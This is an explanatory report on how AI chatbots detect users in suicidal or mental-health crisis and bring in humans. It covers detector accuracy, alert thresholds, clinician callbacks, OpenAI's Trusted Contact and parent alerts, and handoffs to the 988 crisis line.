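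A filter's specificity is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases it was tested on. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a message filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. The harmless half were about topics such as appointments, insurance and test results, and the filter's specificity was 99.2%. On an outside set of messages, specificity fell to 85.9%, while sensitivity stayed at 98%.

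The difference is even larger for Cerebral's detector. Its developers first tested it on messages from the week before a recorded crisis, when even the harmless messages often sounded troubled, and its specificity was 12%. On a month of ordinary messages, it was 97%. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless test cases, which were posts from online communities about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. Some of those posts may have deserved a flag, because the test counted them as safe based on the community they came from.

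Evidence from real chatbot conversations is rarer. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations with Ash and had a separate language model look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read the conversations this model had flagged but Ash's live monitor had missed, and confirmed 80 real cases. The live monitor had caught 456 of the flagged conversations, so it found at most 85% of the real cases in the flagged group. The chatbot had given the user crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, but a company that relied on this monitor to call in a human would not have been alerted to any of the 80. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the sample covers only users who had agreed to share their data for research.

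### How many alerts would be real

Sona's test results can replace the hypothetical detector in the earlier example. Take a million conversations and assume that 0.15% are real cases. The assumption is rough, because OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, not of conversations, and someone who has one conversation about suicide may have many others about work or cooking. With Sona's measured rates:

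- real cases: 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500, all of which the detector flags
- false alerts: 998,500 × 2/309 ≈ 6,460
- share of alerts that are real: 1,500 ÷ 7,960 ≈ 19%

So about four in five alerts would be false, even though the detector made only two mistakes in 367 test conversations. Two errors in 309 are also too few to estimate the specificity precisely. At the lower confidence limit of 97.7%, the detector would raise nearly 23,000 false alerts, and only 6% of all its alerts would be real. Spending five minutes reviewing each alert would take about 2,040 hours instead of 660.

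Real cases are more common on a mental health chatbot than on a general assistant, because people come to it to talk about their problems. In a random sample of 600 conversations with Ash, one such chatbot, clinicians found six real cases, or 1%.

| Specificity | Alerts that are real, if 0.15% of conversations are real cases | Alerts that are real, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7% (lower confidence limit) | 6% | 31% |
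| 99.4% (measured) | 19% | 61% |
| 99.8% (upper confidence limit) | 43% | 83% |

The table assumes that the detector finds every real case. The right-hand column seems realistic, based on Ash's figures. The language model that Stamatis and colleagues used for their audit had a specificity of 99.2% in the random sample, and six of its 11 flags were real cases.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms where crises are rare, and recommend that humans check the alerts. A detector that works acceptably in a mental health app could therefore overwhelm the staff of a general assistant with false alarms.

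### What detectors find hard

Indirect hints are the hardest to detect. In the tests by Byun and colleagues, every model did worst on the early, ambiguous signs, and one open model, gpt-oss-120b, missed 127 of 237. None of the models in their published example reacted when a user announced being 100 days "clean", which implied past self-harm. When a user said an ex "was abusing me", all of those models treated the abuse as past, though the clinicians judged it to be ongoing.

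Chatbots that must notice a crisis while holding the conversation can do even worse. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models in conversations with people caring for a relative. On average, the models recognized 36.9% of explicit crisis statements and 13.8% of indirect ones. Another language model did the scoring, and the results are provisional. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that newer models react earlier. In a ten-turn conversation about suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 out of 10 for crisis detection on the first turn. The older GPT-4o reached a similar score only around the ninth or tenth turn, after the user had made the crisis completely explicit.

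*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. A separate detector can call in a human even when the chatbot's reply is poor.

A detector will also raise false alarms if it takes exaggerations such as "work is killing me" literally. *Copewell* (2026) reports that its support chatbot caught all 30 crisis test scenarios, some of which used metaphor or coded language, but tended to flag harmless exaggeration. Thirty scenarios of the developers' own are too few to show how often the chatbot would miss a crisis or raise a false alarm with real users.

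Some users develop a private language. One Ash user had explained a code of shapes and colors in which black meant intense thoughts of suicide or self-harm and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in the code, the live monitor did not flag the messages, because nothing in them mentioned self-harm. The chatbot did interpret the code correctly and offered crisis resources. Slang causes a milder version of the same problem, so detectors need regular updates.

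Much less is known about languages other than English. Nelson and colleagues used only English messages, and Sona's study included only English speakers. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) introduces a test based on Chinese group chats, but only accredited research institutions will have access to the data. Group chats also differ from private conversations with a chatbot.

Most of this work is about suicide and self-harm, although psychosis and eating disorders are also among the main concerns about chatbots. Verily's filter covers both, and it identified at least 88% of the messages in each of its crisis categories. But about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly, and the filter assessed each message on its own. A delusion that grows over weeks may never produce such a direct message. Stamatis and colleagues say their audit method would need separate testing for delusions, mania and disordered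 eating.

### Warning signs from earlier conversations

A detector that checks each conversation separately cannot connect a despairing message on Monday with an ordinary-looking question on Thursday. OpenAI's safety summaries from May 2026 address this problem by carrying warning signs into later conversations. The system keeps the summaries for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or eating disorders.

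OpenAI tested the summaries on invented high-risk cases in which the danger became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 10% to about 14%.

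In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

These notes could also help a reviewer who opens an alert and sees only the latest conversation, but sharing them would let a stranger read about the user's worst moments.

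### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score or a degree of confidence, and the company chooses how high it must be to raise an alert. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. The choice of model can also shift this balance. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three language models look for signs of crisis in the same 3,000 items. They disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, but Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. A company that switched from GPT-5 to Claude would have about 50% more alerts to review.

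The Ash audit shows how staffing can determine the threshold. Stamatis and colleagues ran their auditing model four times on each conversation. For the September 2025 sample, a single flag sent a conversation to clinicians unless the live monitor had already caught it. Clinicians had to read 276 conversations, of which 16% were real cases. They could not sustain that much reading, so for December the researchers required at least three flags out of four. Clinicians then read 68 conversations, of which 51% were real cases.

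The stricter rule may have done little harm. In the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, reviewers found no user at risk who had gone without crisis resources. But this was an audit of old conversations. If a company raises the threshold for live escalation to suit its staff, someone in present danger may get no human response.

False alarms do harm too. Byun and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see repeated false alarms start to distrust the system. A reviewer who has just dismissed 15 alerts may read the sixteenth less carefully. False alarms also affect users. Some of Sona's participants were surprised when a clinician contacted them, even though they remembered the app's warning that this might happen. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice to a Trusted Contact may not exactly reflect what the user is experiencing, even after human review.

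How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alert triggers. An unnecessary helpline banner is a minor annoyance, so Anthropic's classifier does little harm when it flags fiction. But calling a parent or sending the police unnecessarily can do lasting damage. A company could therefore use two thresholds, a low one for showing a banner and a higher one for calling in a human. The man's hint at 2:00 might then bring up a helpline number, and his open statement at 2:20 would alert a reviewer.

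## Bringing in a human after an alert

After the software raises an alert, a human has to open it, decide whether to act and reach the person. Companies usually publish figures for only some of these steps, so two services that both promise a fast response can have very different waiting times.

### Where the time goes

Measured all the way to the person in danger, latency has four parts:

1. from the disclosure to the alert
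2. from the alert to a reviewer opening it
3. from the reviewer opening it to the first attempt at contact
4. from the first attempt to actual contact

Suppose a man tells a chatbot openly at 2:20 that he wants to die and keeps talking to it until 3:30. If the service checks only finished transcripts, as Sona does, and a clinician then takes 11.5 minutes to call, which was Sona's average, his phone will ring at about 3:42, and he may not answer.

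The slowest step differs between services, so the remedy does too. At the telehealth company Cerebral, almost all the delay came before the alert, so hiring more crisis specialists would have saved very little time. At Sona, checking for danger during the chat could save the man more than an hour, but he might still not answer the phone.

### How long people take to act

For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Simon, Swann and colleagues interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had nearly died in a suicide attempt. About a quarter said that less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt, and about 70% said an hour or less. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues instead asked 82 hospital patients how much time had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and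 the attempt. Nearly half said ten minutes or less.

If an alert came at the moment of decision, an hour-long review would be too late for most of the Houston group, and even Sona's 11.5 minutes would be too late for many.

These studies have serious limits. People recalling a suicide attempt may misjudge how many minutes passed, especially if they had been drinking. Those who died could not take part, and they may have planned for longer. It is also hard to say when a decision begins, because someone who decides in five minutes may have had suicidal thoughts for years.

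That last point matters most for live escalation, because a detector can respond to suicidal thoughts before the person has decided to act. If a woman tells a chatbot on Sunday that she has been thinking about suicide and decides on Wednesday to attempt it, an hour's delay in bringing in a human on Sunday does her little harm. This is another reason not to set the threshold for alerts very high. A detector that waits for an explicit plan misses some people altogether and raises the alert for others when they have only minutes left.

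### Sona: quick to call, slow to reach

Glasner and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens after an alert. They studied Sona in two phases, each with a different group of American adults recruited through websites that supply volunteers for research.

| | Phase 1 (April 2026) | Phase 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650, all with at least mild depression or anxiety |
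| Source of alerts | Questionnaire | Questionnaire and conversations |
| Clinicians on duty | Weekdays, 8:00 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time | 24 hours a day, five days a week |
| Ways of getting in touch | Phone, then email | Phone, text message and email |
| People who set off an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Average time to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

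When a participant's questionnaire showed suicidal thoughts, the app displayed crisis lines and a message that someone from the team would be in touch. An alert also appeared in the clinicians' group chat. The first clinician to take it posted an eyes emoji so the others knew somebody was already calling. On the phone, the clinician asked four standard questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the person answered yes to any, the clinician asked whether they were thinking of killing themselves right now and, where needed, helped them write a safety plan. If nobody picked up, the clinician emailed a list of services and called up to three more times over the next three days.

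The software delivered all 365 alerts. The median times to the first contact attempt were 5.4 and 7 minutes, shorter than the averages, but the researchers could calculate this time for only 91 of the 284 alerts in phase 2. They also don't report how long it took to reach people after the first attempt, and most people were never reached.

Text messages seem to have helped clinicians reach people. Of the 98 alerts in phase 2 that led to contact, clinicians got through by phone for 58, by text for 28 and by email for 5, with no method recorded for the rest. In phase 1, when clinicians followed up unanswered calls by email alone, only 2 of the 56 people who had not answered the phone replied. The phase 2 group was also more distressed and the clinicians worked longer hours, so texting may not explain the whole improvement.

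Many of the people who could not be reached were still using the app. In phase 1, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with Sona after their alert, as did 55 of the 99 in phase 2. Together they had 990 more conversations. This doesn't show that they were safe, but it suggests that a clinician could reach them better by writing to them in the app than by calling from a number they did not recognize. Glasner and colleagues suggest a more modest version, in which the chatbot asks the follow-up questions.

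Weekends were a weak point in phase 2 because the clinicians were off duty. Only 11 of the 284 alerts came in at the weekend, since the app gave the questionnaire only when clinicians were working. People could still talk to the chatbot at weekends, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came in then. The longest delay in the published figures is 58 minutes, so they leave out any alert that waited from Saturday until Monday.

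Across both phases, 75 people completed the clinicians' questions, and only one was having suicidal thoughts at the time. This person's first questionnaire had triggered an alert at the start of the study, but they did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, their second questionnaire triggered another alert. They did not answer the phone but replied to a text, and told the clinician that they had suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. They declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach their emergency contact. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited the person, who denied any intention to die and did not go to hospital.

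The detector worked and the staff called promptly, but the person still went a month without help from Sona's clinicians. This case is also a reason not to assume that the other people who never answered were in less danger than those who did.

The participants who spoke to a clinician mostly welcomed the call. Seven gave interviews, and several said it was reassuring that a real person had called. But the call surprised people, and one was uneasy about giving a stranger an emergency contact's number. Interviewees suggested a full-page notice at sign-up and an estimate of when the call would come, either of which might persuade more people to answer. Nobody interviewed those who had avoided the call, and they might have been less enthusiastic.

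### Reading the conversation before calling

Sona's clinicians called after any sign of suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, however mild. This saved time, but many of the calls were unnecessary. In phase 2, clinicians found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts in 30 of the 71 assessments they completed.

Another approach is for a clinician to read the conversation first. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 125 adults used an early version of a chatbot from the company Spring Health for two weeks. The detector, which the team had set to be very sensitive, flagged ten people, five for possible harm to themselves, two for possible harm to others and three for possible harm from others. A clinician read every flagged transcript within two hours and decided that none of the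 ten needed a call. The five self-harm alerts came from remarks about experiences such as fearing death during a panic attack or feeling like a burden, and none involved suicidal thoughts.

Reading first spared ten people a worrying phone call, but the pilot provides little evidence of how the arrangement would work in a crisis. The researchers, who work for Spring Health, had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, and the workload was light, at fewer than one alert a day. Because nobody needed a call, the pilot didn't test the step at which Sona lost most people. Two hours would also be a long wait for someone in immediate danger.

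A service could combine the two approaches by having a clinician call at once when someone states a plan, but read the conversation first when the signs are ambiguous.

### Whom to call

Sona's clinicians are trained to assess risk and can ask for a welfare check, but they are strangers to the people they call. A therapist who already treats the person knows their history and may recognize when a bad night is typical for them. Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot is built around this relationship and notifies the client's own therapist. The same arrangement could have helped many Sona users, because 18 of the 25 people clinicians reached in phase 1, and 44 of the 73 in phase 2, already had mental health care. Glasner and colleagues suggest involving that provider where it is safe, partly because sending people to emergency services can damage their trust. But few therapists answer messages overnight,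 so a service that relies on them still needs someone on duty then.

A parent may be in the next room, and can sit with a child or take them to hospital. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team behind the chatbot Tessa, told Engadget (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*) that she favors notifying parents about eating disorders, because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers relies on their families. She added that some parents are unhelpful or may be part of the problem. If a teenager's father is violent, alerting him could put the teenager in further danger.

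Alerting a friend the user has chosen, which is the option OpenAI offers to adults, avoids some of that danger because the user can leave out anyone they fear. But friends have no training and may not see a message for hours.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026. Users set it up before a crisis. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that the user names one adult in the settings and must give that person's email address, with the option of adding a phone number. ChatGPT then sends an invitation, and the feature becomes active only if that person accepts within a week.

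If the monitoring software raises an alert, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the friend. OpenAI says it also encourages the user to contact the friend directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. Direct contact could be the fastest way to bring in a human, since the user doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. But the warning could frighten someone who doesn't want the friend to know, and users can remove their contact at any time.

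Trained reviewers then read the conversation, and OpenAI hopes they will usually do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, the friend receives an email, a text, a WhatsApp message or a notification in ChatGPT. The sample message names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the friend to reach out. It includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises friends to check in calmly and directly, and tells them they do not need perfect words.

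The one-hour aim applies only to the review, so the contact may read the notice later. If the man writing at two in the morning gave only an email address for his sister, she might not see it until breakfast. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone for their safety.

The feature also does nothing for people who have not set it up, and many users may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other users, and none had ever seen it mentioned. A colleague opened a new account and saw nothing about it during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT first suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that it had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers.

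OpenAI also said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. The friend still has to accept the invitation, so the feature may come too late to help that night. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally the company would offer it to every user before any emergency. People in focus groups run by the nonprofit Now Matters Now, many of whom had survived a suicide attempt, had asked for something they could set up while thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was less sure it would suit people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others.

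Low enrollment limits the feature more than slow review does. The share of people in danger whom a friend actually reaches is roughly:

share enrolled × share detected × share reached

Suppose that 20% of the people in danger have named a friend as a contact, that the detector and reviewers correctly identify 90% of them, and that the friend gets through to 42% of those identified, the same share that Sona's clinicians reached in phase 2. A friend would then reach about 8% of the people in danger, or 38% if everyone had named a contact. The 20% is invented, and a friend may well do better than a stranger on the phone, but halving the review time would not change either result much.

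### Alerts to parents

For users aged 13 to 17, ChatGPT can alert a parent instead if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violent activity and, since August 2026, eating disorders. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the message.

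Earlier alerts were much slower. In November 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. The warnings took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and sometimes none came.

Common Sense Media ran two more tests of the alerts for *ChatGPT for Teens*, its assessment of ChatGPT's teen version, published in October 2026. In the first, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and played one of four teenagers in crisis. Two of the teenagers described suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and two described an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

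The second test ran for weeks on accounts that had discussed many mental health topics. Before the teen version launched, an account registered to a 13-year-old produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, a different account produced two more, both within an hour of the testers raising those topics. These later alerts did not include the time of the conversation that triggered them, so a parent could not tell whether the danger had begun ten minutes earlier or the night before.

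OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to a help page. The company disputed the findings and defended its linking process, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The testers checked their records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) writes on behalf of the testing team that alerts also failed on accounts linked for well over three hours, and that the team stands by its conclusion.

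OpenAI's answer explains some but not all of the missing alerts. Accounts linked for less than three hours show only that a family has no protection for the first few hours after linking, which parents should know. The other accounts are evidence of failure, though Common Sense Media does not say how many there were.

Its explanation for the failures is less certain. The testers conclude that alerts depend more on a long history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. But the new accounts were free and the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so the type of account might also matter. Outside testers also can't tell whether the software missed a conversation or a reviewer read it and decided not to alert the parent. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many conversations its software flags, how many its staff confirm and how long each step takes.

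The Tech Times headline count of two alerts across 450 prompts makes the system look worse than the evidence justifies. Many of those prompts did not involve a crisis, and no parent would want a separate alert for each of the 251 that did. A fairer measure would be whether a parent hears about each crisis in time to act. Some competitors appear to do better. Common Sense Media reports that in its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

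OpenAI told Engadget that it currently limits alerts to linked accounts, so teenagers without a linked parent are not covered. The company did not say what it does when its software flags one of these teenagers.

### Watching from the start

These delays all happen because the human isn't present when the danger appears. In the 2026 clinic study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, a physician watched every conversation live. A physician who is already present doesn't have to wait for an alert or hope that the patient will answer a call from an unknown number.

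Oversight takes up the physician's time. In the Spring Health pilot, participants used the chatbot for a median of 142 minutes over two weeks, so watching all 125 would have taken about 300 hours. Reading the ten flagged transcripts took no more than five hours, assuming at most half an hour each. Watching every conversation would also have covered those the detector did not flag, but research on vigilance suggests that a person who watches hundreds of uneventful hours is likely to lose concentration.

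Continuous watching makes the most sense for short sessions with a high chance of trouble, such as the first trials of a new system. The AMIE study cannot show how well continuous watching works in a mental health crisis, because it left out patients with such complaints.

### Alarms that nobody answers

A detector can also flag message after message without any human responding. Adam Raine's parents allege that this happened to their son, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. According to the complaint they filed against OpenAI that August, the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safety system ended the conversations, notified his parents or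 directed him to human help. In an NBC News interview cited in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, his mother, Maria Raine, said that ChatGPT knew her son was suicidal and had a plan, but did nothing.

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a court filing in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. But such a referral does not alert another human.

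If the numbers in the complaint are right, a better detector would not have been enough. In the month the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. That may have happened in some of these conversations, but 23 flags at over 90% confidence would have exceeded even a strict threshold. At the time, OpenAI described human review only for users who planned to harm somebody else, so apparently no one reviewed flags about self-harm.

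The pattern may have been less clear to a reviewer at the time than it is in hindsight. A novelist who writes about suicide for months could also collect hundreds of flags, and the complaint does not show how many other users had similar totals. Still, a reviewer could have learned a lot by reading a few of the conversations. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, the month after the lawsuit. Under the current rules, Adam's parents could have received an alert only if he had linked his account to theirs.

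## Handing a person over to a crisis line

A chatbot that refers a suicidal user in the United States to 988 is sending them to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers whose counselors answer calls, texts and online chats from people in distress. The network has received over 23 million contacts since it adopted the number in July 2022, and volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

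### Reaching a counselor

*Suicide Prevention* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the network handles calls, texts and chats. A caller first chooses from a menu that includes local counselors, a Spanish-language service and the Veterans Crisis Line. If the caller chooses local help, the system uses the phone's approximate location to find a center nearby. If nobody there answers within two minutes, the call moves to a national backup center. Unanswered texts and chats move after five minutes. The network tries local centers first because their counselors know which clinics and mobile crisis teams are nearby.

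Texts are still routed by area code, and chats by the zip code the person enters. A student from Ohio who texts from a dormitory in Texas may therefore reach a counselor in Ohio. The federal agency in charge, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), plans to start routing texts by location by April 2027. The backup centers work only in English, so callers who choose Spanish stay in the same queue however long it gets.

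GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) contains the latest official figures for the whole network, covering October 2024 to September 2025. It also covers the Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs with its own staff.

| | 988: share answered, by month | 988: average wait, by month | Veterans Crisis Line: share answered | Veterans Crisis Line: average wait |
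|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 89–90% | About 30 seconds | 99% | 8.6 seconds |
| Texts | 95–99% | About 1 to 9 minutes | 98% | 27.1 seconds |
| Chats | 77–95% | About 1 to 5 minutes | 89% | No data |

Someone who has been typing to a chatbot may well prefer to keep typing, but people who text or chat with 988 usually wait longer than people who call. Text and chat conversations last longer than calls, and some states don't staff them around the clock. In the worst month for chats, nearly one person in four left or lost the connection before a counselor answered.

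The real wait is also somewhat longer than these averages suggest. SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* explains that timing starts only after the person has chosen a service, so time on the menu does not count. The averages also leave out people who gave up, such as someone who waits eight minutes for a reply to a text and then puts the phone away.

How often and how quickly crisis centers answer varies widely by state. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) shows that Rhode Island centers answered 99% of their calls, after an average of 1.6 seconds, while Texas centers answered 68%, after an average of 49 seconds. The other Texas callers hung up or went to a national backup center. Many of them therefore spoke to somebody, but probably not to anyone who knew the local services.

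### What the counselor does

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires the network's counselors to ask everyone about suicide, including people who called about something else. They ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether the person has done anything today to harm themselves. The policy's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. Someone who has already harmed themselves may need medical help before a longer conversation.

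If the person has had recent thoughts of suicide, the counselor assesses their desire to die, intent, capability and buffers, which are the people and reasons that help keep them alive. The counselor uses these to judge whether the risk is imminent, meaning that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless somebody acts. Centers may use their own grades for less urgent risk. Mental Health Minnesota, for example, distinguishes people who have thoughts of suicide from those who have a plan but no immediate intention of carrying it out.

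The counselor then tries to reduce the danger by listening and by involving the person in deciding how to stay safe. This often seems to work even in serious cases. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reviews a study by Gould and colleagues of 491 calls at eight centers in which the counselor believed the risk was imminent. In 192 of these calls (39%), the counselor judged by the end that the danger had fallen enough to make an emergency response unnecessary. These figures are based on the counselors' own judgments and do not measure how the callers were a week later.

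The counselor and the person may also write a safety plan together, which lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and steps to make their surroundings safer. The counselor ends by offering follow-up contact if the person needs it. In July 2026, the average call lasted about 12 minutes in California and 16 in Texas.

Most people who contact a crisis line need no further help that day. In one state that NRI (2025) studied, the contact center resolved 78% of contacts itself, and 21% needed a mobile crisis team, a group of mental health workers who go to the person.

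### How crisis lines check their own people

Crisis lines have long had to decide when a second person should look at a conversation, and they use all three timings. Whenever a 988 center is open, a supervisor, not just a colleague of the same rank, must be available to help counselors decide what to do about someone at imminent risk. Ideally, the counselor gets the supervisor's approval before asking for emergency services. Afterwards, a supervisor reviews every such request, preferably within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive response would have worked.

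988 counselors need prior approval only for the most drastic step they can take, which is sending emergency services. They do this on about 2% of calls, so requiring approval is practical, whereas approving every sentence a counselor says would be impossible. A chatbot company could similarly let the system talk freely but require a human decision before anyone calls the police or a parent.

Crisis Text Line, a separate American service that relies on trained volunteers, does more of its supervision during the conversation. Paid supervisors watch the volunteers' chats as they happen and can help or step in. The service also uses software to scan people's opening messages and move those who seem to be in the greatest danger to the front of the queue.

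This ranking resembles a chatbot's risk detector, but its mistakes are less serious. If a suicidal woman opens with "hey, bad night", the software may put her behind people who stated a suicide plan. She waits longer, but a volunteer still answers her and can ask about suicide. If a chatbot's detector misses the same message, no human may ever see it. Ranking works because everyone in the queue eventually reaches a human, which no general chatbot could realistically promise.

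The Veterans Crisis Line has the most detailed published checks. Its monitors listen silently to a sample of conversations and score them against 48 standards, such as whether the responder assessed suicide risk correctly. In fiscal 2025, responders failed fewer than 5% of checks on all but three standards. One exception was screening for a suicidal plan or intent, which they failed 5% of the time. Even trained staff who know that someone may be listening sometimes leave out a central question, so a fair test of a chatbot would compare its failure rate with theirs.

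The line had 1,149 responders and 132 supervisors in April 2026, about nine responders per supervisor. Attention suffers when a responder handles several conversations at once. Task & Purpose, citing an earlier GAO audit, reports that responders took less than 30 seconds on average to answer a veteran's text when it was their only conversation, but close to a minute when they had another. People in these overlapping conversations were also more likely to give up. A reviewer following ten chatbot conversations on one screen would probably have even more difficulty.

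### Four grades of handoff

A chatbot can hand someone over in ways that demand more or less from the person in danger:

- **Displayed number.** The chatbot shows the line's number or web address.
- **One-tap contact.** A button opens the call, text or chat.
- **Transfer with a summary.** The system connects the person and sends the counselor a short account of the conversation.
- **Warm handoff.** The first helper stays with the person until the counselor has taken over. A report from the University of Chicago notes that this also goes by the name "attended transfer".

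| Grade | Where people drop out | What the counselor learns | Who is responsible in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Before dialing, at the menu or in the queue | Only what the person says | In practice, the person in danger |
| One-tap contact | Before tapping, at the menu or in the queue | Only what the person says | In practice, the person in danger |
| Transfer with a summary | When asked for permission, or in the queue | The main points, if the summary is right | Unclear, unless the company and the line have agreed on it |
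| Warm handoff | When asked for permission, and less often in the queue | The main points, and answers to the counselor's questions | The first helper, until the counselor takes over |

Most people who don't reach a counselor after a chatbot suggests a crisis line probably never call. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Suppose a chatbot shows the number to 1,000 people in crisis, 200 of them call, and counselors answer 90% of the calls. Then 180 people speak to a counselor. Answering every call would add 20 people, whereas doubling the number of callers at the same answer rate would add 180. The share who call after a chatbot suggests it may differ from one in five, but if it is close to that, chatbot companies can do more good by getting people to call than the line can by answering faster.

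A button that dials the crisis line saves people from copying the number, which matters when they can barely think. It doesn't help someone who is afraid of what the counselor will do, or who believes their problems aren't serious enough for a crisis line. The chatbot would have to ask that person what is holding them back and explain what the call will be like.

The main benefit of sending the counselor a summary of the chat is that the person doesn't have to explain everything again, which they may not have the strength to do after a long conversation. But a wrong summary could mislead the counselor about how much danger the person is in. The counselor should still ask directly about suicide, and the person should be able to read the summary and refuse to share it.

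A summary could also include his address if he agrees to give it. In 8.4% of imminent-risk calls at the 988 centers that reported data on them, emergency services went out but could not find the person.

988 uses location data from callers' own phones to route them to a local center. If a chatbot company placed the call from its own switchboard, the system might send a man in Maine to a counselor in California. 988's menu options can also change. It closed its option for LGBTQ+ youth in July 2025, and for about a year, a chatbot that still told gay teenagers to choose that option would have sent them to a service that was unavailable. KFF's *988's LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) describes the service as running again.

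Whether a chatbot can give a warm handoff depends on what the first helper is expected to do. A chatbot can keep talking to someone through a nine-minute wait for a text counselor, which no hotline could afford to pay staff to do for everyone. But if the person stops replying, the chatbot alone can't find out whether they reached the counselor, fell asleep or are in danger. A human reviewer could follow up, but only if one is on duty and already knows about the person. At a minimum, the chatbot would ask whether the person got through and alert a reviewer if they say no or don't answer.

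A chatbot company that shows a crisis line's number usually doesn't know whether anybody answered. 988 holds its own centers to a stricter standard. When a center requests emergency services, it must confirm that responders made contact with the person, and its policy must say what staff do if they didn't.

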